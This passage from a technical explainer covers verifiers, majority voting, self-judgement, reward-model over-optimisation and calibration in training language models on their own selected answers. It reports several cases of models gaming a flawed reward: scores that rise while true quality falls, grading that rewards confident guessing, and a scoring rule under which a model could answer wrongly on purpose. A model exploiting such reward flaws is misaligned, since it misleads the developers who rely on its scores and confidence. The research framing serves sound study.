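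In another experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote news summaries and the researchers compared ways of choosing which ones to train on. A version of Llama 3 that was better at summarising was hardly better than random choice as a verifier. Llama 2 did better by selecting the summaries it found most predictable. A model that writes better answers is evidently not always better at choosing among another model's answers, so developers should measure t and f on the drafts they actually have. Part of Llama 2's success may have come from having eight times as many articles to choose from as the original training set contained.

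Developers can also use the verifier's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of this in *Rate or Fate?* and found that accuracy rises when t exceeds f and falls when f exceeds t. In this model, as long as t exceeds f, a noisier verifier slows training but does not lower the final accuracy. They saw the same reversal in experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model.

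*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance of verifier errors. Peak scores on unit tests (small automatic checks of code) stayed between 0.87 and 0.91 as long as the verifier rejected at most 30 per cent of right answers and passed at most 30 per cent of wrong ones. The peak score fell to 0.78 when both error rates were 50 per cent. Most of these figures come from a single run.

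Both studies added the verifier's errors artificially and at random, which makes them easier to average out. A real verifier may make the same mistake on every draft of the same kind. If it ignores the word "federal" and gives extra weight to the Appenzell passage, f exceeds t on the Swiss question, even if t is three times f across the whole set.

### What can serve as a verifier

The main options differ in what they need and in which errors they are likely to miss.

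| Verifier | What it needs | Wrong answers it is likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Thousands of human comparisons | Answers with features that people usually like, such as length |
| Check that the quotation supports the claim | Retrieved passages | Claims from a bad source or a selective quotation |
| Majority vote | Several drafts with comparable answers | Common misconceptions |
| The model judging itself | Only the model | Mistakes the model also makes as a judge |
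| Mutual consistency of labels | Many similar questions | Answers that fit a consistent pattern other than truth |
| Synthesis of several drafts | Several drafts, and a judge for open-ended questions | Errors that the drafts share |
| Trained self-verification | Worked solutions to the training questions | Errors unlike those in its training |

The published results for these methods come from different tasks and models, so they do not give a ranking.

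### Why a supported answer can be false

A support check should reject the draft with the answer 1990, because its quotation is about a cantonal vote. Other false answers can pass even if the check makes no mistakes.

A draft can be fully supported and still wrong because its source is wrong, as when it quotes a travel website that mistakenly says Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1959. Selective quotation can have the same effect when the source is accurate. An article might say that Switzerland voted on women's suffrage in 1959 and, in the next sentence, that about two-thirds of the voters rejected it. Quoting only the first sentence would seem to support 1959 as the year women gained the vote. GopherCite's reward model and raters could not have detected such an omission without the rest of the page.

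Suppose 90 per cent of right drafts and 10 per cent of wrong drafts come with a quotation that supports them. A perfect support check then has a t/f of 9, which gives 93 per cent purity when the selection formula is applied to the running example. Reading the quotations more carefully cannot raise the purity, because the wrong drafts that remain are supported by their quotations.

Further improvement has to come from information outside the quotation, such as the rest of the page, the reliability of the website or a second source. If a second source independently supports right and wrong answers at the same rates as the first, requiring support from both raises t/f to 81 and purity to 99 per cent, but lowers coverage to 49 per cent. However, websites often copy from one another, so two pages may not be independent and may repeat the same mistake.

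### Votes and shared errors

Majority voting needs no trained verifier. If each of five drafts has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, most of them will be right 68 per cent of the time, and with 15 drafts this rises to 79 per cent. But voting tends to select the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 1971 but the model answers 1959 on 60 per cent of its attempts and 1971 on the rest, a vote among 15 drafts will choose 1971 only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single draft.

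Asking different models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make, although some of the shortfall against the best model may come from the weaker models' votes.

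Researchers disagree about how much it helps to mix models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging pairs of answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28 per cent of its comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant when each vote was counted as independent evidence, but not after correcting for shared errors.

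Voting can still work well when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can outperform process reward models, which score an answer step by step. Requiring unanimity removes many errors, but it cannot remove those where every model gives the same wrong answer. The paper calls the chance of such an error the shared-error floor.

### Letting the model judge itself

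*Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking one copy of a model questions and asking another copy whether the answers are truthful. Developers would then train the first copy to give answers that the second accepts. This needs questions but no human labels. The post predicts little improvement in truthfulness, because the model might only learn a style that it rates as more truthful. A commenter suggested fine-tuning on the accepted answers, which would make the proposal a form of rejection sampling.

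The post also suggests giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, then training it to reach the same verdicts without them. This would be a small round of amplification and distillation for the judge. It seems more promising than self-judgement alone because the passages can contain facts the model lacks.

The generation-verification gap is the improvement a model gets by using its own judgement to select among its answers. It tends to grow with scale, but it can also be zero. When the eigenvalue network listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60.4 per cent of the time. The candidate it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the answer it gave without a list.

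Anthropic researchers and their collaborators tried a more elaborate form of self-judgement in 2025. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for labels that make sense together, instead of judging each answer separately. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label, given all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different final answers to the same problem as correct. α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

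ICM usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the model's most likely label and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search continues. It can also return to earlier examples and correct bad starting labels.

Models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging TruthfulQA answers and solutions to school maths problems. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels whose errors were random, so the usefulness of a set of labels depends on more than its accuracy.

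Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0 per cent on a standard test, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on human labels. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained with the final reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons against a version trained with the human-labelled one. Both versions were much weaker than the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training.

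ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. It would have the same difficulty with a fact the model had never learned. ICM also has to fit many examples into the model's input at once, so it is poorly suited to answers with long retrieved passages.

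This kind of method can also be misled by a prominent concept other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, including one that needs less computation than ICM and produces labels about as accurate. On statements by politicians and others, most methods detected political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Performance also fell when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when the data included questions with no definite answer. Combining several methods helped only partly. Both the uneven labels and the questions without definite answers are likely in the training loop, where a good model's drafts are mostly right and some questions will be ambiguous.

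### Combining drafts into a new answer

Synthesizing a new answer from several drafts, unlike selecting one of them, can produce an answer that none of them contains. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave eight drafts to a frozen copy of the original model and asked it to write one improved answer. The drafts can then earn rewards for agreeing with this answer. For maths, a draft earns the reward if its final answer matches. For open-ended questions, the frozen model turns the new answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor, and a separate judge works out the share of criteria that each draft meets.

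On 500 competition maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was right 79 per cent of the time with a single draft, 81 per cent with a majority vote and 85 per cent with synthesis, in which it compared eight drafts and wrote a new answer. Giving it only one draft to improve raised its accuracy by 1 percentage point, so most of the benefit came from comparing drafts. Synthesis gave a different answer from the vote on about 5 per cent of problems and was right in 86 per cent of those cases. On about 1 per cent of problems, it was right when all eight drafts were wrong.

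Training on these rewards improved scores by up to 33 per cent relative to the original models on the maths problems, and by up to 30 per cent on HealthBench, a set of conversations about health. The maths models were trained and tested on the same problems, although the training did not use the correct answers. For HealthBench, GPT-4o, a much stronger model than those being trained, judged answers during training and graded the final test. The HealthBench gain therefore relied on outside help and may partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

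A synthesised answer to a factual question would also need its own support check, because the model could combine a date from one draft with a quotation from another that does not support the date. Synthesis becomes less useful as training makes the drafts more alike, because there are fewer disagreements to resolve.

### Training a model to find its own mistakes

A flaw in a plausible solution is much easier to find with a correct solution for comparison. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used this to train a verifier in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They showed a model a faulty attempt and the correct solution, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible feedback. They then trained a copy of the model to match those probabilities after seeing only the attempt, and also rewarded it for correctly accepting or rejecting the attempt. Once trained,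 the verifier doesn't need the correct solution.

In the experiments, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote a solution, and the verifier either accepted it or explained what was wrong so that the model could try again, for up to 20 rounds. On maths problems that the model originally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 20.6 per cent with an untrained verifier and 27.4 per cent with a trained one. Training the verifier made a much larger difference on the hardest science questions, where accuracy was 2.1 per cent with the untrained verifier and 21.0 per cent with the trained one. A trained verifier with half as many parameters did almost as well on the maths problems.

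At the same coverage, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times higher, which is the most relevant result for training data. Wu and Raghunathan also found that repeated checking made accepted answers more reliable with the trained verifier but not with the untrained one.

The method requires a set of questions with correct solutions, so developers still need reliable answers, but at an earlier stage. They could train the verifier on questions with known answers and then use it on others. The researchers did not settle whether the method would work for open-ended reasoning, and checking a historical claim may depend more on knowing the facts than on spotting a flaw in an argument.

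### When more selection makes answers worse

Sampling more drafts gives the verifier more good answers to choose from, but also more bad answers that it could mistake for good ones. If each draft has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving a false answer with a convincing quotation, a set of 64 drafts has a 73 per cent chance of including at least one. Over-optimisation happens when developers select so strongly for a high score that actual quality suffers.

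Researchers measure the strength of selection by how far it changes the distribution of answers, usually with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection changed an answer's probability, averaged over the chosen answers. It is measured in nats.

For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Let u be a draft's position in a ranking of all possible drafts by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. For the best of n drafts, the probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 drafts must all rank lower. The average value of ln u for the chosen draft is −1/n, so

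KL = average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n can move the distribution of answers by at most 0.6 nats for 4 drafts, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. Ties and repeated drafts make the change smaller.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to quality as this number grows. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these to choose among drafts. As n increased, true quality fell behind what the smaller models' scores predicted, and eventually it declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

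R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the benefit disappears. Quality is highest when d equals α/(2β). The researchers fitted this curve using up to 1,000 drafts, then found it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Some of the shortfall is luck. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real. This would slow progress but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

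Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the drafts did not worsen over-optimisation, although the researchers tried only two sizes. The experiment could not capture errors in people's own judgements, because another model took the place of human judges. Results with WebGPT's questions looked similar. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

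Developers cannot use the verifier's score to decide when to stop adding drafts, because it can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall. They can instead audit three sets of 400 answers, with each answer chosen from 4 drafts in the first set, 16 in the second and 64 in the third, and stop adding drafts when accuracy no longer improves. When accuracy is around 82 per cent, audits of this size can reliably detect only differences of more than about 5 percentage points.

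## Calibration: whether the model knows when it is right

A reward model's score ranks drafts, but developers cannot tell from a score of 2.3 how often answers with that score are right. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Developers can take the confidence from the probability the model assigns to its answer, from the share of its drafts that reach the same answer, or from a percentage the model writes after the answer.

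These sources can give different numbers. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, so it may split probability among "1971", "in 1971" and "7 February 1971", which all make the same claim. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research, Evans argues that calibration on claims may matter more than calibration on particular strings, and that models should preferably express their confidence in words, as people do.

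### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives a confidence for each answer. Developers sort the answers into bins by confidence and count the correct answers in each bin.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
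| Above 80% | 400 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

This model is right 60 per cent of the time, but its average confidence is 70 per cent. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − average confidence_b|

Here it comes to 10 percentage points, usually written 0.10. The result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries, and small bins produce gaps by chance. In a bin of 25 answers that each have a 70 per cent chance of being correct, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

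The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the total at 90 per cent confidence and 0.25 at 50 per cent. If every answer in the table had its bin's average confidence, the model's Brier score would be 0.23.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that gives every answer 60 per cent confidence, and is right that often, has an ECE of zero but lacks discrimination. A second model, also right 60 per cent of the time, assigns 90 per cent confidence to half its answers and 30 per cent to the other half, and both figures are accurate. A threshold that keeps only the more confident half gives 90 per cent accuracy at 50 per cent coverage. In the selection formula, this threshold passes 75 per cent of right answers and 12.5 per cent of wrong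 ones.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the model that gives every answer the same confidence and 0.81 for the one that tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. With a single confidence value in each bin, it splits exactly into

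Brier = a(1 − a) + Σ w_b(c_b − a_b)² − Σ w_b(a_b − a)²

where a is overall accuracy, w_b is a bin's share of the answers, a_b its accuracy and c_b its confidence. The middle term measures miscalibration, and the last rewards bins whose accuracies differ. For the overconfident model in the table, this gives 0.24 + 0.0125 − 0.0225 = 0.23. The model with uniform confidence scores 0.24, slightly worse despite its perfect calibration. The one that separates its answers scores 0.15.

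Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. If developers know that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent of the time, they can relabel them as 75 per cent. Relabelling doesn't affect discrimination as long as the answers stay in the same order. A developer who keeps the half of the answers with the highest confidence therefore needs only discrimination. Calibration is needed when the developer wants a particular accuracy, or has to weigh the risk of an error against the work needed to avoid it.

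### What the loop uses confidence for

The most direct use of the model's confidence is to drop doubtful answers before training. The model can also use its confidence to decide when to search. Suppose its closed-book answer is right with probability c and a grounded answer is right with probability s. If δ is the value of the resources a search uses, as a fraction of the value of a right answer, searching is worthwhile when s − c is greater than δ. A model that is overconfident about its closed-book answers will search too rarely. The model also has to estimate s, since a poor search tool can make its answers worse.

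Developers can send the remaining doubtful questions to people, but some are not worth a person's time. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, an interview with a DeepMind researcher, Irving distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. A model may be unsure when Appenzell Innerrhoden let women vote, and one human answer would settle this. It may be equally unsure which of two good explanations a rater will prefer, but if the choice depends on the rater's mood, the model will learn little from the answer.

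Irving and Adam Gleave tried to separate epistemic uncertainty from other uncertainty in reward models by training several copies and using their disagreement to estimate it. The reward models' overall predictions were well calibrated, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly correlated with their errors. Irving suspects this was partly because every copy started from the same pretrained model. Starting from different pretrained models would be very expensive, and even partial copies are large. Retraining a fifth of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla means storing 14 billion parameters per copy, or about 280 gigabytes for ten copies.

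Dropping doubtful answers also skews the training set towards easy questions. In the earlier example, the model is 90 per cent confident on half its questions and 30 per cent confident on the rest. Out of every 100 answers, the threshold discards 15 correct ones, all to questions the model usually gets wrong. Those answers would probably have taught it the most, because accuracy can rise by up to 70 points on the discarded half but by at most 10 on the other.

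Developers can reduce the tilt by setting a separate threshold for each topic or level of difficulty, although this lets in more wrong answers. They can also have the model run more searches and write more drafts for the doubtful questions, and they can ask people about those that remain unclear.

### GopherCite's abstentions

Menick and colleagues had GopherCite decline a question when the reward model scored its best draft below a threshold. When it answered 70 per cent of questions, more than 90 per cent of its answers to Natural Questions were plausible and supported, compared with 80 per cent when it answered them all. On ELI5 the figure rose from 67 to more than 80 per cent.

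The threshold also rejected many good answers. The published figures imply that up to 57 per cent of the answers withheld on Natural Questions, and up to 36 per cent on ELI5, would have been judged good. Even so, Menick and colleagues found that the reward model's score was a better basis for withholding answers than the probability the answering model gave its own draft, either before or after reinforcement learning.

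Supported answers were often false on TruthfulQA, where raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent true and informative. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Developers could fact-check a sample of answers at each score level in the training loop and use the share that were true as the confidence for that level. That would correct the calibration, but the reward model would still give some false answers high scores.

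### Measurements from 2022 to 2026

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022), the best-known early study, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model was shown a question with one of its own answers, and the probability it gave to the answer being true was recorded as P(True). Larger models judged their answers better, and seeing several of their other answers to the same question first also helped.

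P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before proposing an answer, that it will answer a question correctly. Models trained to make this prediction could do so only partly on new kinds of task, where their calibration was worse. Their predictions rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source, which is encouraging for a model that has to judge whether its search has found enough.

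Calibration can deteriorate in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before this stage to 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in a model trained with human feedback, but they largely corrected it by adjusting a single setting that flattens the model's probabilities. Flattening the probabilities would not restore lost discrimination, so this kind of damage is mostly to calibration.

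These models are now several generations old, and the more recent evidence is about declining to answer, not calibration curves. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered a then-record 57 per cent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis. But when the model did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining nearly nine times out of ten.

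Together these figures imply that out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and about 38 wrongly, and declined about 5. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was therefore about 60 per cent, only 3 points higher than its accuracy on all questions. The model may still have assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers. If so, developers could use those probabilities to filter its output.

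### Why grading rewards guessing

Some errors follow from learning to predict text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned someone's birthday cannot work it out from other people's.

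According to their theory, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones. The rate at which it writes false statements will be at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. So if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one without post-training) should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

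The bound applies to models whose probabilities are roughly calibrated, as the researchers argue they are after pretraining. A model that spreads its probability over many dates can be calibrated, but a date sampled from that spread will usually be wrong. The model has to decline to answer to avoid the error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that accuracy can never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

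Most tests discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One declines the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that guesses scores 64 and the one that declines scores 60, even though the guesses included 36 false answers.

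Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, proposes subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 9 points above 90 per cent. With a penalty of 1, the model that declined would still score 60, but the guesser would score 28.

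Kalai and colleagues think developers should change how the main tests are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests will not outweigh all the others that reward guessing. They published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The training loop can create the same incentive. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing an answer correctly, and developers draw 16 drafts. If the drafts are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one is right. A verifier that recognises right answers will keep the lucky guess and discard any draft that expresses uncertainty. Every kept answer may be correct, but fine-tuning on them teaches the model to answer similar questions confidently even when it is guessing.

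### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can state its confidence and earn a reward for accuracy about that as well. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score:

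R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q, the confidence the model states, equals p, the probability that its answer is right, because the slope with respect to q is 2(p − q). If an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60 per cent confidence and 0.20 when it states 100 per cent. Ordinary grading gives an average of 0.60 whatever confidence the model states.

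The separate y is necessary because a model rewarded only for its Brier score could deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence and receive no penalty. With y included, the best expected reward for an answer is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

Some other proper scoring rules would fail here. The logarithmic rule, which scores the natural log of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper by itself. But if it were added to y, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being correct, given with 50 per cent confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

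Damani and colleagues report that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on types of questions not in the training set, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But the reward needs a reliable y. If a biased verifier supplies it, the model will learn to predict how likely the verifier is to accept an answer.

### Learning when to search and when to hedge

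In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a way to teach calibration without rewarding any statement of confidence. They had three copies of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 answer questions as a team. One copy received the question and had no search tool, but it could ask the other two for help. One helper could search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each helper could answer from memory or after a search, and marked its reply as an answer or a hedge.

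The copy that had asked then chose a final answer. The whole team received one reward, which was the word overlap between this answer and the correct one, minus a small penalty for each search. The reward did not depend directly on whether a helper had hedged correctly.

A numerical example shows why the team should still learn to hedge. Suppose that on a biomedical question, the PubMed helper is right 80 per cent of the time if it searches and 30 per cent if it guesses, while the Wikipedia helper is right 30 per cent of the time either way. Searching lowers a helper's reward by 0.05. If both search and reply confidently, the asker has to choose at random and is right 55 per cent of the time, so each helper's reward is 0.50 after the deduction. If the Wikipedia helper guesses and hedges, the asker takes the PubMed answer. The PubMed helper's reward rises to 0.75 and the Wikipedia helper's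 to 0.80, and neither can gain by changing its choice.

Eisenstein and colleagues proved that, in a simplified game, this is the only stable outcome when the better tool's advantage over guessing outweighs the effort of searching and the two tools differ enough in quality. If both tools beat guessing and are almost equally good, either helper may end up searching, so a hedge doesn't reliably show which helper is less accurate.

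For training, they ran the team 32 times on each question. They grouped the runs by the sequence of actions, such as searching and then answering, and found the sequence with the highest average reward. If that average passed a low threshold, they fine-tuned the model on the best run with that sequence. This guards against the lucky guesses described above, because one correct guess barely raises the average of a group of runs that usually fail. They repeated the process for three rounds, then tested copies of the model individually.

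The table compares the trained model with the original model, which was only given examples in its prompt. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, while PopQA and EntityQuestions are about people, places and other things that have Wikipedia articles.

| Search tool and questions | Original: F1 | Original: searches | Trained: F1 | Trained: searches |
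|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, BioASQ | 0.577 | 98.4% | 0.568 | 22.8% |
| Wikipedia, BioASQ | 0.423 | 97.2% | 0.538 | 18.2% |
| Wikipedia, PopQA | 0.338 | 99.5% | 0.321 | 48.0% |
| PubMed, PopQA | 0.112 | 97.7% | 0.235 | 19.1% |
| Wikipedia, EntityQuestions | 0.521 | 99.4% | 0.434 | 36.2% |

With a suitable tool, the trained model did almost as well as the original model on BioASQ and PopQA while searching much less. It did much better than the original when the tool was unsuitable, partly because it avoided unhelpful pages. Better search decisions cannot explain all of that gain, because the original model scored only 0.41 on BioASQ without searching. Training probably also improved the model's closed-book answers or brought their wording closer to the reference answers. On EntityQuestions, which was not in the training data, the trained model searched too little and its score dropped by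 0.087.

The researchers also compared this method with training the model directly to answer when it was likely to be right and to hedge otherwise. Direct training gave slightly better-calibrated hedges on familiar questions, but the model's decisions about when to search transferred less well. On EntityQuestions with the Wikipedia tool, the directly trained model searched only 13.1 per cent of the time and scored 0.373.

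In another version, the asker could see which helper had sent each reply, so it could learn to trust the PubMed helper on medicine whether or not it hedged. Calibration became much worse, which is good evidence that the hedges had improved because the team needed them. But the reward still depends on having correct answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues tested only one model on short factual questions. A team rewarded for agreeing with its own majority would have no comparable reason to hedge when the majority was wrong.

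### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

In fine-tuning, the usual loss for an answer to which the model gives probability q is −log q, which is lowest when q is 1. If the training labels come from the world and are right with probability p, the average loss is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest when q equals p, so learning from such labels encourages calibration. But a model's own majority answer is the same label every time, however narrow the majority, so the loss pushes q towards 1.

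Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives its majority answer to each question in 60 per cent of drafts. That answer is right on 60 per cent of questions, so the vote share is perfectly calibrated. Developers then train the model on its majority answers over several rounds.

| | Before training | After some rounds | After more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that agree with the majority | 60% | 80% | 95% |
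| Single drafts that are right | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| Majority answers that are right | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration error of the vote share | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Brier score of the vote share | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Distillation raises the accuracy of single drafts from 52 to 59 per cent, because the model learns to give in one draft the answer it used to reach by majority vote. Accuracy cannot exceed 60 per cent unless training changes which answers are in the majority, but confidence can keep rising to 100 per cent. On the Swiss question, a model that usually answers 1959 would give that answer with increasing confidence.

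Real questions start with different vote shares, which makes the vote useful for selecting answers. As all the shares approach 100 per cent, the same threshold admits more wrong answers, and the developers can no longer rely on the vote as a verifier. Training on every draft in proportion to its votes would avoid the extra confidence, but it would only teach the model the probabilities it already has. In Hex, training on shares worked because the search supplied information that the network lacked. A language model similarly needs new evidence or a verifier that can sometimes reject the majority answer.

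### Testing each round on held-out questions

Developers can detect this drift by testing the model on a fixed set of questions that have known answers and are never used for training. The set should include the hard questions that the loop tends to drop, since testing only on the kept questions would hide overconfidence on the dropped ones. Agreement among drafts cannot replace the known answers, because the drift inflates agreement.

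After each round, the developers run the new model on the whole evaluation set with the same prompts and sampling settings. They record accuracy, average confidence, Brier score, AUROC, and accuracy at a fixed coverage such as 70 per cent. They should score closed-book and grounded answers separately, because training can raise the model's confidence in answers from memory without changing how it uses evidence. If confidence rises by 10 points and accuracy by 1, most of the rise in confidence is calibration drift. Rescaling the confidence on a separate set of checked questions may be enough if AUROC stays level. If AUROC falls, rescaling will not restore it, and the developers should go back to the previous model or change how they select answers.

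Testing the model on the same questions after every round of training makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a round corrects 80 wrong answers and turns 40 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 4 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2 points. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 questions would give a margin of about 4 points, so the same improvement could be chance.

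The developers can also test whether the model acts on its confidence. *Reproducing the experiments*, the code that accompanies the *Nature* paper, tests four frontier models on 4,326 short factual questions with different instructions about abstaining. Developers could run a similar test after every round, once with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer and once with a 9-point penalty. A model with useful confidence should decline to answer more often under the larger penalty, and the answers it gives only under the smaller penalty should be wrong more often than those it gives under both.

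## Training the model on the answers it kept

After choosing which answers to keep, developers must decide what the model should learn from each one. They can train it on the answer alone, on the answer with its evidence, on the whole search record, or on a preference for a kept draft over a rejected one. Here are the four training targets for the question about when Swiss women gained the federal vote.

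| Target | What the model sees | What it learns to write | What this mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The question | 1971 | The fact itself |
| Answer with evidence | The question and the retrieved pages | 1971, a page title and a sentence about that year's referendum | Reading and quoting |
| Search record | The question and the results so far | A query, a command to open a page, a command to quote, then 1971 | How to search |
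| Preference | The question | The 1971 draft rather than the 1959 draft | Which of its own drafts are better |

### The training objectives

For the first three targets, developers usually minimise the same loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the model's input, y_t is the next token (a word or part of a word) in the target, and p is the probability the model gives that token. The targets differ in what x contains and in which tokens count towards the sum.

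With a bare answer, x is only the question, so the model can lower the loss only by making 1971 more probable from memory. With evidence, x also includes the retrieved pages, which already contain the date, so the model can lower the loss by getting better at finding and copying the right sentence and has little need to store the fact. When training on a search record, developers compute the loss on the model's own commands but not on the text that the search engine returned. Including that text in the loss would train the model to write web pages, and it might learn to invent search results.

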